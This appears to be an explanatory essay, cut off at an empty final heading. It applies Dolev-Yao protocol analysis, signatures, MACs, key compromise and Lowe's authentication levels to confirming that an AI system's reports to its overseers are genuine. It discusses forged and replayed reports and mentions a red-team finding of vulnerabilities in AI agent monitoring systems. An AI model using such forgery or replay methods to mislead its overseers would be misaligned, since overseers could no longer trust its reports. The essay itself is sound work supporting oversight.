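# Authenticity without secrecy: Dolev-Yao verification and confirming the source of an AI system's messages to its overseers

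## Authenticity, secrecy and the Dolev-Yao attacker

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, built with cryptography, that lets parties reach some goal over a network they do not trust. One goal is secrecy, which means that no outsider learns a given message or key. Another is authenticity, which means that a message accepted as coming from a sender was sent by that sender and has not changed on the way. Since the 1980s researchers have checked protocols against an idealised opponent, the Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the whole network but cannot break the cryptography. A protocol can meet one goal against this attacker and fail the other. The difference matters to people who supervise AI systems, because much of what they know about a system reaches them as messages, such as reports, log entries, and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

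Suppose a company, the provider, runs a language model that tests software. An overseer (a person, an institution or a monitoring program) receives the report "test run 17 failed, I stopped". The report need not be secret, but the overseer has to know whether it came from the system named on it, since somebody else could have written it or changed "passed" to "failed" along the way.

The overseer may well be outside the company that provides the AI system. The AI company Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

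### What "the claimed source" can mean

The "I" in the report could refer to several things. One is the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users today cannot check that a response came from the model the developer names. A routing service might have substituted another model to save money, or an attacker might have tampered with the tokens, the word fragments that make up the output. Reading the reply closely cannot rule this out, because a substitute can also write well. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that outside evaluators have a similar problem, because they cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves.

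The overseer may instead mean one particular run of the model. The same weights serve many conversations at once, each with its own inputs and history. If somebody in another conversation had asked the model for a sample failure report, the right weights would have produced the sentence, but the overseer would learn nothing from it about test run 17.

"The source" can also mean the harness, the software that passes the model its inputs and carries out its actions. A harness often writes the log as well, so the harness, rather than the model, might have written the line after a test program returned an error code. Finally, "the source" can mean the provider's account, the name and credentials under which messages leave the company. Any employee or program with access to those credentials can use them to send a message.

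In protocol analysis, a principal is a named party identified by the keys it holds. Model weights are a file, and the company that stores the file has access to any key kept in it. In practice, the keys are kept on a server, in the harness or with the account. A cryptographic check therefore identifies whoever controls the key, and the overseer needs further evidence to tell which weights or run produced the message.

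### What the attacker can do

Dolev and Yao (1983) point out in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* that public-key encryption works well against someone who only listens, but that an "active" saboteur can still defeat a badly designed protocol by impersonating users and altering messages. In their model, every user X has a public encryption function E<sub>X</sub>, which anyone can apply, and a private decryption function D<sub>X</sub>, which only X can apply. Each function undoes the other. The saboteur is a legitimate user who can start conversations and be contacted by others. It can also obtain every message on the network, block a message, substitute another and claim a false name.

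Their first example shows that this attacker can learn a secret without breaking the encryption. Alice sends Bob a secret M as E<sub>B</sub>(M), with both names written outside the encryption. Bob confirms receipt by sending M back, encrypted for whoever the message names as its sender. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with its own and forwards it. Bob decrypts M and, following the protocol, returns it encrypted for the saboteur, which can then read it. Dolev and Yao prove that putting the sender's name inside the encryption makes the protocol secure, but adding another layer of encryption to the repaired version makes it breakable again.

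Later versions of the model state the attacker's abilities as rules for deriving new terms from known ones. Sundararajan, in *Formal modeling of cryptographic protocols*, writes X ⊢ t for "from the set of terms X, one can derive t". In words, the rules are these:

| What the attacker holds | What it can derive |
|---|---|
| Two terms | The pair of them |
| A pair | Either part |
| A message and a key | The message encrypted with that key |
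| A ciphertext and the matching decryption key | The plaintext |
| A message | Its hash, a short fingerprint |
| A message and a signing key | The signed message |
| A signed message | The message inside |

The attacker can derive only what repeated use of these rules yields. This is the assumption of perfect cryptography, under which the attacker cannot read a ciphertext without the right key. Syverson and Cervesato (2001) explain in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* that the attacker cannot perform statistical or other cryptanalytic attacks. They still call it much stronger than the usual adversaries in distributed computing, because every message between honest parties passes through it. Most modern cryptographic proofs use a computational model instead, which Barthe (2026) presents alongside this one in *Formalization of Security*. In that model, the adversary is a probabilistic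 computation, usually with limited resources, and the proof puts an upper bound on its chance of success.

In Sundararajan's formulation of the rules, a party can receive a term t under any sender's name whenever the attacker can derive t, so the name on a message is not by itself evidence of who sent it.

### Secrecy first, authentication later

Meadows remarks in *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Protocols*, a survey from the 1990s, that the original Dolev-Yao model could detect only failures of secrecy. The 1983 paper supports this. Dolev and Yao say that they are mainly interested in protocols for sending a secret plaintext, M, between two users. They define a protocol as insecure if the saboteur can reduce an intercepted message to M by applying some sequence of available operations. Impersonation appears throughout the paper as a way to obtain M. A protocol therefore counts as secure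 even if the receiver accepts a forged message, as long as M stays hidden.

One of Dolev and Yao's own results illustrates the limitation. Diffie and Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, had proposed an authentication scheme in which Alice sends E<sub>B</sub>(D<sub>A</sub>(M)). Bob removes the outer layer with his private function and the inner one with Alice's public function. Only Alice could have applied D<sub>A</sub>, so the inner layer works much like a signature. Dolev and Yao classify the scheme as not secure, because the saboteur can use Bob's replies to extract M. That is correct as a judgment about secrecy, but their definition does not cover whether Bob would be right about who sent the message.

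Meadows also notes that participants in the 1983 model cannot remember anything from one step to the next. Many authentication protocols need that memory, for instance to check that the random number a participant receives back is the one it sent.

Authentication got its own formal logic in 1988, when Burrows, Abadi and Needham first publicly presented what is now called BAN logic, after their initials. BAN logic tracks what honest parties are entitled to believe. As Syverson and Cervesato give it, the central rule is that if P believes k is a good key for talking with Q, and P receives X encrypted with k, then P believes Q once said X. In a public-key version, P draws the same conclusion from a message signed with Q's private key. Neither rule requires X to be secret.

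BAN had the opposite gap to the 1983 model, since it could be used to reason about authentication but not to prove secrecy. Meadows recounts a counterexample by Nessett, a protocol that passes a BAN analysis but reveals a principal's secret key. BAN's inventors replied that they had assumed principals do not divulge their keys. Meadows answers that somebody has to verify this assumption, because the protocol itself may leak them. This matters to an overseer because even when an AI system's report is public, the key used to prove its source must stay secret.

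Analysts combined the two lines of work when they applied the Dolev-Yao attacker model to richer protocols and added authentication to the goals. According to Barthe, the model came into extensive use in verification after Lowe discovered that an intruder could attack the Needham-Schroeder protocol by placing itself between two parties, which is known as a man-in-the-middle attack.

### Definitions over all possible runs

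Both goals are statements about every possible run of a protocol. A run is one complete or partial history of sends and receives, including the attacker's interference, and is unrelated to the "test run" in the report. A protocol keeps a term t secret if the attacker cannot derive t at any point in any run. It provides authenticity if, in every run, whenever a receiver accepts a message as coming from a given principal, that principal sent it earlier. Sundararajan states authentication in the same form: if A finishes the protocol with B, then B started a session of it. Stricter and looser variants differ in what they guarantee about repetition and about the parties' view of each other.

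The report about test run 17 shows that secrecy and authenticity do not imply each other. If the provider sends the report as plain text, both fail, because the attacker can read it and can also send its own message, "test run 17 passed". If the provider encrypts the report with the overseer's public key, the attacker cannot read it, but can encrypt its own message with the same key, and the overseer cannot tell the difference. If the provider instead signs the report and leaves it unencrypted, the attacker can read it by the last rule in the table, but cannot forge a different report without the signing key. The overseer then has what cryptographers call an authentic channel, which anyone can read but nobody else can use to send messages under an honest party's name.

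### Signatures, MACs and authenticated encryption

A signature is a value that a principal makes with a private signing key, which only the principal holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can be posted on a website. But the overseer needs assurance that the public key belongs to the provider. This usually comes from a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted party that ties the key to a name.

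A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag computed from a message and a secret key that the sender and receiver share, so anyone who can check the tag can also make it. As Meadows informally puts it, if only Alice and I know the key, a message protected by it came from "either Alice or me". An overseer who receives an AI system's report can rule out having written it because they remember not doing so. A regulator who is later shown the report cannot rule out the overseer, and every other monitoring system that receives the key is another possible author.

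Authenticated encryption hides a message and makes any alteration detectable. In its common form, it too uses one key shared by both ends, so it leaves the same doubt about which of them wrote the message. Secrecy and authenticity both depend on that key, so anyone who steals it can read the reports and write new ones. None of these three tools stops a replay, in which an attacker resends yesterday's valid report today.

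### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof in the Dolev-Yao model covers every run of the protocol, including attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. It does not cover stolen keys, faulty random number generators or programming errors.

Automated tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif search for such proofs, or for attacks. The general problem is undecidable when participants can create fresh values (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2026, *AutoTam*), so the tools must rely on heuristics or restrict the search. An attack that a tool finds is a definite result about the modelled protocol, but finding none in a limited number of sessions does not rule out attacks in longer histories. The analysed model may also differ from the software people run. Wilson and colleagues reduce this risk by generating the Tamarin model from an executable description of the protocol.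 They prove that the properties Tamarin verifies over all runs also hold for the executable description, under the usual Dolev-Yao assumptions about cryptography.

Prototypes only test whether such a system can be built and what resources it needs. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. In the tests Pogorelec reports, it needed about 72 times as much computing effort per graphics processor as ordinary serving. Its developers do not guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol in the proof assistant Lean and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

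Controlled tests are better at showing that a system fails than at showing that it is safe. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several novel vulnerabilities. If the tester had found none, the systems might still have been weak in places the tester did not try. Expert assessments can also cover combinations of techniques that no one has yet tested together, but they rest on judgement.

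Observing a deployed system shows what a provider chose to build, including any compromises. But outsiders usually see only the interface, and if they haven't heard of any forgeries, that may be because nobody attempted one or nobody noticed one.

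## Proofs that a channel can be read by everyone and still be authentic

Cryptographers were working on messages that outsiders could read but not forge long before anyone had to supervise an AI system. The problem came from arms control. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, each country would keep monitoring posts on the other's territory, and the posts would send their readings home over lines the host controlled. The owner of a post had to know that the host had not altered the readings. The host wanted to read everything the post sent, because the owner might also use it for spying.

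In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) describes a simplified solution he calls authentication without secrecy. The sender adds some bits that the receiver expects, such as a row of zeros, to each message and encrypts the result. The receiver decrypts it and checks for those bits. With 48 message bits and 16 zeros, only 2<sup>48</sup> of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible ciphertexts decrypt to an acceptable message, so a forger who picks a ciphertext at random succeeds about once in 65,536 tries.

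The host needs a key to read these messages. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, a host that receives it in advance can also encrypt false readings. The owner could release each key only after the message had gone through, but until then the host would have to trust that the message contained nothing but the readings. With two keys, the post encrypts with one that it keeps secret, and the host gets only the one for decryption. The host can then read each message before passing it on but cannot make a new one, and a digital signature now does the same job.

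In a second paper, *The Practice of Authentication* (1986), Simmons examines how openness affects security against a forger with unlimited computing power. The sender and receiver secretly agree on an encoding rule E, which turns an observation S into a message M, and the forger has to guess E. Simmons measures the forger's uncertainty as entropy, H. If the forger sees M but does not know S, the useful uncertainty is at most H(E | M). If the forger also knows S, the limit is H(E | M, S), which is never larger than H(E | M). Publishing the content can therefore make forgery easier, but the forger still has to guess as long as enough uncertainty about E remains.

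Simmons also discovered that the authenticating part of a message could carry hidden content. Desmedt (1988) explains in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* that this left the host's worry about spying unresolved.

### An old claim about shared keys

*Unconditionally Secure Authentication Schemes and Practical and Theoretical Consequences* (Desmedt, 1986) gives examples of systems that provide either authenticity or secrecy without the other, even though both ends share one key. Some cryptographers had doubted that this was possible, and the paper quotes Denning's claim that in symmetric systems "secrecy cannot be separated from authenticity".

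The one-time pad keeps a message secret without protecting its authenticity. The sender combines each message bit m with a random key bit k, used only once, to get c = m ⊕ k, which is 1 when the two bits differ. An eavesdropper learns nothing about m from c. But an attacker who flips c always flips the bit the receiver decrypts. If an AI system's report were a single encrypted bit, 1 for "passed" and 0 for "failed", the attacker could reverse the result without knowing what it was. Adding 64 zeros to the end of a longer message for the receiver to check would not help, since the attacker can leave those bits alone.

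For authenticity without secrecy, Desmedt sends the message in the clear with a tag. The sender and receiver share a secret random string h<sub>i</sub> of q bits for each message bit m<sub>i</sub>, and the tag is

R = m<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> ⊕ m<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> ⊕ … ⊕ m<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub>.

The sender combines the strings that belong to the 1s in the message. To change bit i, an attacker has to change R by exactly the string h<sub>i</sub>, which it can only guess, with a 1 in 2<sup>q</sup> − 1 chance of being right. A message of all zeros always has a tag of all zeros, so the parties must agree never to send one. Any other message can be public, however much computing power the attacker has.

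But Denning's claim does hold for the key, because anyone who learns the strings h<sub>i</sub> can compute a valid tag for any message, just as Simmons's host could forge readings with a single shared key.

### Rules for three kinds of channel

Mödersheim and Viganò (2009), in *Secure Pseudonymous Channels*, state the separation as rules for a Dolev-Yao attacker. They use a notation from Maurer and Schmid in which a bullet marks the secured end of a channel:

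- A •→ B : M is an authentic channel. B can rely on A having sent M and having meant it for B.
- A →• B : M is a confidential channel. A can rely on only B being able to receive M.
- A •→• B : M is a secure channel, which is both authentic and confidential.

The rules below list what the attacker can do on each channel. knows(M) means the attacker knows M, dishonest(A) means the attacker controls the name A, and auth, conf and sec mean that a message is on an authentic, confidential or secure channel. If everything to the left of an arrow holds, the attacker can bring about what is on the right.

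| Channel | Sending | Receiving |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | knows(B), knows(M), dishonest(A) ⇒ auth<sub>A,B</sub>(M) | auth<sub>A,B</sub>(M) ⇒ knows(M) |
| Confidential | knows(B), knows(M) ⇒ conf<sub>B</sub>(M) | conf<sub>B</sub>(M), dishonest(B) ⇒ knows(M) |
| Secure | knows(B), knows(M), dishonest(A) ⇒ sec<sub>A,B</sub>(M) | sec<sub>A,B</sub>(M), dishonest(B) ⇒ knows(M) |

On an authentic channel, the attacker receives every message but can send only under the name of a dishonest party. On a confidential channel, the attacker can send anything to anyone but receives only messages addressed to a dishonest party. Both restrictions apply on a secure channel. These limits are strict because the attacker has no other rules for these channels.

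Suppose an honest provider P sends an honest overseer O the report M, "test run 17 failed, I stopped", over an authentic channel. By the receiving rule, the attacker learns M. It can then compose a false report M′, "test run 17 passed". But O accepts M′ as P's report only if auth<sub>P,O</sub>(M′) holds, and it holds only if P sends M′ or the attacker uses its sending rule, which requires dishonest(P). Since P is honest and did not send M′, O never accepts it in any run. The argument doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so it holds even if P makes every report public.

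On a confidential channel, the sending rule does not require dishonest(P), so the attacker can pass M′ off as P's report even though it cannot read M.

An authentic channel does not guarantee that O receives the report. A message also stays on the channel after O receives it, so O may accept the same report more than once (the replay problem).

### Building the channel from signatures

The rules describe an ideal channel, which people could also create with sealed envelopes or by meeting in person. Mödersheim and Viganò give a version that uses public-key cryptography on an ordinary, insecure network. To send M to B over the authentic channel, A transmits

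{atag, B, M}<sub>inv(ak(A))</sub>.

Here ak(A) is the public key for checking A's signatures, and inv(ak(A)) is the matching private key. The label atag marks the message as part of an authentic channel. Anyone can extract M from the signed message, but only someone with inv(ak(A)) can sign a different message. For a secure channel, A signs in the same way with a different label, then encrypts the result with ck(B), B's public encryption key.

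The signature covers the recipient's name so that no one can redirect the message. Suppose the provider signed its report without naming a recipient and then encrypted it for an outside evaluator. A dishonest evaluator could decrypt the signed report and re-encrypt it for a regulator, who would think the provider had sent it to them. On a public channel, the evaluator could forward the report without decrypting anything. According to Mödersheim and Viganò, leaving out the recipient's name has often caused problems in security protocols. If the signature covers the name, the regulator can see that the provider addressed the report to someone else.

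The label matters too. Mödersheim and Viganò construct two protocols that are each correct alone but fail when the same people run both. In both, A signs B's name followed by a value, so B can mistake a value A signed for one purpose for one signed for the other. A provider that used the same key and format for sample reports and real ones would run a similar risk.

Mödersheim and Viganò prove that the signature version matches the ideal rules. Every attack on the ideal channel has a counterpart in the signature version. The converse matters more to an overseer because it means that the signatures create no new attacks. It holds if honest receivers can decrypt and read every part of the messages they get, and if the attack does not depend on passing off one type of data as another, such as a name as a random number.

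### A signature identifies whoever holds the key

Mödersheim and Viganò allow the attacker to have several names. In these rules, dishonest(A) means that A is one of those names, which is the case if the attacker has the long-term keys needed to work under it. The rules treat a lying provider the same as an honest provider whose keys someone has stolen, so a valid signature on an AI system's report establishes only that someone used the signing key.

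Mödersheim and Viganò also cover senders whose real names nobody has confirmed. Such a sender can use a public key as a pseudonym, which belongs to whoever knows the private key. The receiver can then tell that several messages came from the same source, a property called sender invariance, without knowing who the source is. An overseer who has a public key for an AI agent, but no certificate tying it to the agent, is in this position. The overseer could establish that the same key holder signed the log entries for March and April, but not whether that key holder was the agent named in the log.

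A valid signature may not show that the signer has seen the text. In another example from Mödersheim and Viganò, A encrypts M for B and signs only a hash of M. A dishonest participant can intercept the message, replace A's signature with its own on the same hash, and send the result to B. B then believes that the participant sent M, although the participant cannot read it. Under the usual definitions of authentication, this is not an attack, because a dishonest party may claim to have said anything. Mödersheim and Viganò add a rule that makes it one. Without such a rule, a company that only forwards encrypted AI outputs could sign a report it has never read.

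### Which secrets can leak

Saying that a channel's secrecy has failed may mean that outsiders can read the messages or that a key has leaked. If outsiders can only read the messages, the channel is still authentic, by the newspaper argument.

Now suppose the provider signs each report and encrypts it for the overseer, and the overseer's decryption key leaks. The attacker can read every signed report, but in Mödersheim and Viganò's rules the leaked key only decrypts ciphertexts. Making a new signature still requires the provider's signing key, so the reports remain authentic in this case too.

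The result would be different if the provider signed with its own decryption key and that key leaked. Roe, in *Cryptography and Evidence*, notes that Needham's earlier notation assumed a key pair could always serve both purposes. Roe uses separate pairs for encryption and signing and does not assume they are related. Separate pairs are not enough if a protocol uses decryption as proof of identity. Horvat (2017), in *Real-world verification*, gives the example of a card reader that encrypts a random number for a card and waits for the card to send the number back. Anyone with the card's decryption key can impersonate the card.

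If a shared MAC key leaks, authenticity fails, as Desmedt and Simmons both concluded for shared keys. The leak can happen at either end, so a provider that shares one MAC key with ten monitoring systems gives a thief ten more places to steal it from. With signatures, the monitoring systems hold only a public key, which a thief can't use to forge messages.

Authenticity also fails if the sender's signing key leaks, even though the proof remains formally correct. Mödersheim and Viganò define an attack on authentication as a state in which B has accepted M as coming from A, A never sent M to B, and A is not dishonest. Once the attacker has A's keys, A counts as dishonest, so a forged message in A's name is no longer an attack under the definition, and the theorem gives the overseer no assurance about messages from A. The overseer cannot detect a forged report from the messages, because it passes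 the signature check just as a real one does. An old report that the overseer first sees after the leak is also in doubt, since a signature alone does not show when it was made.

### When the receiver's own keys have leaked

In Mödersheim and Viganò's rules, a party is either honest, with its keys safe, or dishonest. An overseer who follows the protocol but whose keys somebody has copied fits neither description. *Actor Key Compromise* (Basin, Cremers and Horvat, 2014) studies this situation, pointing out that a party may lose its long-term keys despite its best efforts, because of weak key generation, a break-in, a subpoena or coercion. The paper identifies conditions under which a protocol can and cannot still let that party communicate securely with others.

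Copying the overseer's keys does not help a thief forge a signed report, because the overseer checks the report with the provider's public key and uses no secret of their own. But a thief who could also change the overseer's files could replace the provider's public key with the thief's own and then forge reports.

An authenticity check that relies on the receiver's secrets can fail if an attacker learns them. Horvat shows this with Lowe's corrected version of the Needham-Schroeder protocol. Alice sends Bob a random number n<sub>A</sub>, encrypted for him. Bob replies with n<sub>A</sub> and his own number, n<sub>B</sub>, encrypted for Alice. When Alice sees n<sub>A</sub> again, she concludes that the reply came from Bob, because only he could have read her first message. But an attacker with Alice's decryption key can read n<sub>A</sub> in Bob's reply. The attacker can then replace n<sub>B</sub>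 with a different number and re-encrypt the reply for Alice, who accepts a number that Bob never sent.

In the repaired version, Bob sends n<sub>B</sub> and a hash of n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> instead of sending n<sub>A</sub> itself. The attacker can still open this reply and read n<sub>B</sub>, but the reply does not reveal n<sub>A</sub>. The attacker cannot get n<sub>A</sub> from the first message either, because Alice encrypted that for Bob. Without n<sub>A</sub>, it cannot replace n<sub>B</sub> with a different number and compute the right hash. Alice's decryption key no longer keeps Bob's reply secret, but she can still rely on the reply being his.

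Basin and colleagues also prove that some protocols cannot be repaired in this way. As Horvat states the result, it applies to protocols that meet two conditions:

- They use only symmetric cryptography and hashing.
- Whenever a participant creates a new random value, it first sends the value in a form that others can extract with the right keys, and not inside a hash or as an encryption key.

If the receiver's keys have leaked, such a protocol cannot provide even aliveness, a very weak form of authentication that requires only that the other party has done something at some point. With one shared key, for example, Alice stores everything Bob uses to identify himself to her, so anyone who copies her keys can impersonate him to her.

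This affects protocols in international standards. In *Improving the ISO/IEC 11770 standard for key management techniques*, Cremers and Horvat (2015) examined a standard for setting up and managing cryptographic keys. All 13 key establishment mechanisms in its second part are necessarily vulnerable because they use only symmetric cryptography and hashing. In the third part, which uses public-key methods, automated analysis found four of eleven key agreement protocols vulnerable. The standard already contained suitable replacements for all four.

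Public-key methods do not guarantee resistance, as those four protocols show. Cremers and Horvat describe another example, a three-message version of the Unified Model protocol. Its participants authenticate messages with a MAC, and each can compute the MAC key from their own private key and the other's public key. An attacker who has copied the overseer's private key can therefore compute the same MAC key that the overseer uses to check messages, and use it to send messages in the provider's name.

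In the strongest of the four attacker models, the attacker has everyone's long-term keys except those of the party the receiver wants to talk to. Horvat also reports that the team repaired five vulnerable protocols and verified two others as resistant. One was the transport layer of SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. The other was a version of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, in which both sides authenticate themselves and agree on a fresh key by the Diffie-Hellman method. Other versions of TLS did worse, and Basin and colleagues successfully attacked a mutually authenticated TLS connection. An overseer who receives an AI system's reports over TLS therefore needs to know which version and settings the connection uses.

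### Building a secret channel from authentic ones

Authentic channels are useful even to people who want secrecy. In Mödersheim and Viganò's main example, A and B create a secret key by exchanging messages that everybody can read:

1. A •→ B : g<sup>X</sup>
2. B •→ A : g<sup>Y</sup>
3. A → B : the payload, encrypted with the key g<sup>XY</sup>

This is the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The number g is public, A keeps X secret, and B keeps Y secret. A computes the key as (g<sup>Y</sup>)<sup>X</sup> and B computes it as (g<sup>X</sup>)<sup>Y</sup>, which are equal. In the Dolev-Yao model, an attacker who sees g<sup>X</sup> and g<sup>Y</sup> cannot derive g<sup>XY</sup> without X or Y. The third message can therefore travel over an insecure channel, and its payload still arrives as if over a secure one, A •→• B.

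The first two messages need to be authentic. If neither were, the attacker could send each side a value it had generated itself. It would then share one key with A and another with B, so it could read and change everything they sent each other.

Mödersheim and Viganò also consider the case where only B's message is authentic, which gives a secure channel on which A has a pseudonym. Nobody else can read or alter the payload, but B does not know who sent it. Ordinary TLS connections are like this when only the server has a certificate. If an AI provider sends reports to an overseer's server over such a connection, outsiders cannot read them, but the overseer cannot tell from the connection that they came from the provider. The provider would have to identify itself in some other way, such as by using a password or signing the reports.

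Lallemand, Basin and Sprenger checked proofs of this kind in *Refining Authenticated Key Agreement with Strong Adversaries*, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. In their version, A first sends g<sup>X</sup> over an insecure channel. B and then A each send both values over an authentic channel to confirm that they have seen the same ones. The key stays secret even if the attacker compromises other participants, learns keys from unrelated sessions, or obtains A's long-term keys after the session has ended. The proofs do not cover actor key compromise, in which the attacker has A's long-term keys while the session is still running.

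The protocol is proved correct for any authentic channel that meets certain conditions, and both signatures and MACs meet them. The choice between the two therefore doesn't affect the proof as long as both ends keep their keys secret. It matters if the overseer's keys leak, or if the overseer later has to convince someone else that a message came from the AI system.

### The secrets inside an authentication proof

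In *Deriving secrecy in key establishment protocols*, Pavlovic and Meadows (2006) write that "every authentication is based on some secrets, and every secret must be authenticated." A proof of authenticity therefore has to deal with secrecy somewhere. Because the arguments become tangled if an analyst tries to prove both at once, they prove authentication on the assumption that certain things are secret, and leave each assumption to be proved separately.

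Their main example is a challenge and response. A creates a fresh value x and sends B a challenge containing it. When the expected response comes back, A wants to conclude that B received the challenge and then sent the response. This follows if only B could have turned the challenge into that response. At this stage the proof does not depend on any particular kind of cryptography.

Next, the analyst chooses a concrete method. The challenge can be x itself, sent unencrypted, and the response can be B's signature on A's name and x. The earlier assumption now becomes the requirement that only B can produce B's signatures. Pavlovic and Meadows express this by calling the signature B's secret, but everyone on the network can see the signed response, and only the ability to make it is secret.

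They write the general step as

Auth<sub>Q(f)</sub>(G) ∧ Secr<sub>Q(F/f)</sub>(F; G) ⇒ Auth<sub>Q(F/f)</sub>(G).

If an abstract protocol Q, in which a function f produces the response, authenticates the members of a group G to each other, then the protocol still authenticates them when a concrete method F replaces f, provided that only they can compute F. This result does not require the messages to be secret.

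An overseer who relies on such a proof can therefore ask which secrecy assumptions it leaves unproven, and who has checked them. For a signed report, the main assumption is that only the provider can use the signing key. Pavlovic and Meadows add that this can be true only if the session that established B's signature was authenticated, which depended on earlier secrets. Another protocol could authenticate that session, but it would also depend on earlier secrets. At some point the overseer has to get a first public key in a way they already trust, for example from the provider's staff in person.

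## What a proof of authentication establishes about a message

An overseer who has a public key they trust still needs to know what a proof about the protocol guarantees. Researchers have proved many properties under the name of authentication, some much weaker than others. Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, ranked the main definitions by strength. Syverson and Cervesato explain that each definition requires some condition to hold whenever A completes a session of the protocol, apparently with B. The levels differ only in that condition.

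### Lowe's four levels

Let A be the overseer and B the provider whose name is on the report. From weakest to strongest, the conditions are:

- Aliveness: B has taken part in the protocol at some time.
- Weak agreement: B has taken part in the protocol, apparently with A.
- Non-injective agreement: B has taken part, apparently with A and in the expected role, and both have the same values for a stated set of data.
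- Injective agreement: in addition, each session that A completes matches a different session of B's.

Suppose the attacker writes "test run 17 passed" and the overseer accepts it as the provider's report. Aliveness still holds if the provider sent a report to some regulator last year. Weak agreement holds if the provider has ever sent this overseer a report, even one with the opposite result. An overseer who wants to rely on the words of a report therefore needs at least non-injective agreement, and the data agreed on must include those words. If the data included only the number 17, the attacker could still change "failed" to "passed".

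A protocol can satisfy non-injective agreement and still allow replays. Suppose that yesterday the provider sent a genuine report, "all tests passed", and the overseer accepted it. Today a test fails, but the attacker blocks today's report and resends yesterday's, which the overseer accepts. Non-injective agreement still holds because the provider did send that report to this overseer, but injective agreement fails because the provider sent it once and the overseer accepted it twice. *Injective Synchronisation* (Cremers, Mauw and de Vink, 2006) gives the example of an electronic car key. A thief cannot create the encrypted signal that unlocks the car, but can record it and play it back later.

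### The two strongest levels as formulas

Write sent(P, O, m)@j for "at step j, P sends m to O", and accepted(O, P, m)@i for "at step i, O accepts m as coming from P". Non-injective agreement on m then requires, for all O, P, m and i:

accepted(O, P, m)@i ⇒ ∃j: sent(P, O, m)@j ∧ j < i

Injective agreement adds that nobody accepts m at any other step:

accepted(O, P, m)@i ⇒ ∃j: sent(P, O, m)@j ∧ j < i ∧ ¬∃O′, P′, i′: (accepted(O′, P′, m)@i′ ∧ i′ ≠ i)

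The added part compares messages by their content. If the provider honestly sent "all tests passed" on Monday and again on Tuesday, the overseer would accept the same m twice, and the formula would be false although nothing had gone wrong. *Property Specification*, part of the Tamarin manual, therefore notes that m must contain a fresh value, which makes each session's message different.

Wilson, Asplund and Johansson proved in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* (2023) that dropping the condition j < i does not change which protocols pass. Suppose the overseer accepted m before the provider sent it in some run. Because the attacker can block messages, the run could also have stopped right after the acceptance. The provider never sends m in that shorter run, so the protocol fails even without the time condition.

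To check such a property, an analyst marks the steps of the modelled protocol at which each event happens. With the event names used here, non-injective agreement in Tamarin's notation is:

`All o p m #i. Accepted(o,p,m) @i ==> (Ex #j. Sent(p,o,m) @j & j<i) | (Ex x #r. Reveal(x) @r & Honest(x) @i & r<i)`

"All" means "for all", "Ex" means "there exists", # marks a point in time, and | means "or". The part after | is the usual exception for stolen keys, limited here to keys stolen before the overseer accepted the message.

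Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, show how to write common security properties for both Tamarin and ProVerif. The core of their ProVerif query for signatures is:

`event(valid_signature(m, pk(sk))) ==> event(signed_by(sk, m))`

In words, if a signature on m passes the check with a public key, then somebody signed m with the matching private key. The query does not specify a recipient or count acceptances, so it would hold even if an attacker replayed one report to a hundred overseers.

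Tudorache and colleagues drew on 53 studies from 2022 to 2025 that used one of the two tools. They list 25 under authentication or mutual authentication in general, and only five under injective agreement. An overseer who reads that a protocol's authentication has been verified should therefore find out which property was verified. For example, when Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe analysed a draft of TLS 1.3 in 2016, the authentication property they proved did not include injectivity. As Wilson and colleagues point out, that result does not rule out replays, though it does not suggest that they are possible either.

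### Old reports and repeated requests

Injective agreement does not guarantee that a report is recent. The attacker could hold back yesterday's "all tests passed" report and deliver it today. Injective agreement would still hold, because the provider sent the report once and the overseer accepted it once.

The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number that its creator uses only once. The overseer sends a new nonce with each request, and the provider signs it together with the report. Yesterday's report contains a different nonce, so the overseer rejects it. Wilson and colleagues define recent injective agreement, in which the sender must act after the receiver has started the session, and prove that a nonce is enough to strengthen injective agreement into this property. Injective agreement guarantees that the provider sent a report containing the nonce, and nobody could have used the nonce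 before the overseer chose it, so the provider must have sent the report afterwards.

The nonce has to be unpredictable as well as new. Suppose the overseer numbers its requests consecutively and does not sign them. While all tests are passing, the attacker sends the provider request 18 in the overseer's name and stores the signed answer. When the overseer later sends the real request 18, the attacker blocks it and returns the stored answer. Injective agreement still holds, because the provider gave one answer and the overseer accepted it once. Researchers call this a preplay attack. Cremers and colleagues define a property that rules it out, called synchronisation. It requires all of a protocol's messages to occur exactly as prescribed and in the right order.

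An attacker may also be able to choose among genuine answers. Syverson and Cervesato describe a protocol, published by Snekkenes in 1991, in which a central computer queries a set of sensors. Each sensor signs the query, its answer and a nonce that it generates. The attacker can intercept a query, forward it to the sensor several times and pass on only the answer it prefers. An overseer who asks a language model for an assessment could have the same problem, since the model may answer the same question differently each time. In the repaired protocol, the central computer chooses the nonce, and the sensor records the nonces it receives and answers each one only once.

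Some reports, such as alarms, come without a request and so cannot contain the overseer's nonce. A timestamp can limit their age, but the overseer then depends on the clocks at both ends. Syverson and Cervesato quote a design rule by Abadi and Needham that the difference between the clocks must be much less than the maximum age the receiver accepts. An attacker may also be able to renew a timestamp. In the Wide-Mouthed Frog protocol, a server forwards messages with a new timestamp, so an attacker can send a forwarded message back to the server before it expires, receive a newer timestamp, and repeat this until the message is useful. Wide-Mouthed Frog therefore satisfies non-injective agreement but not injective agreement.

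### When only the sender has to be identified

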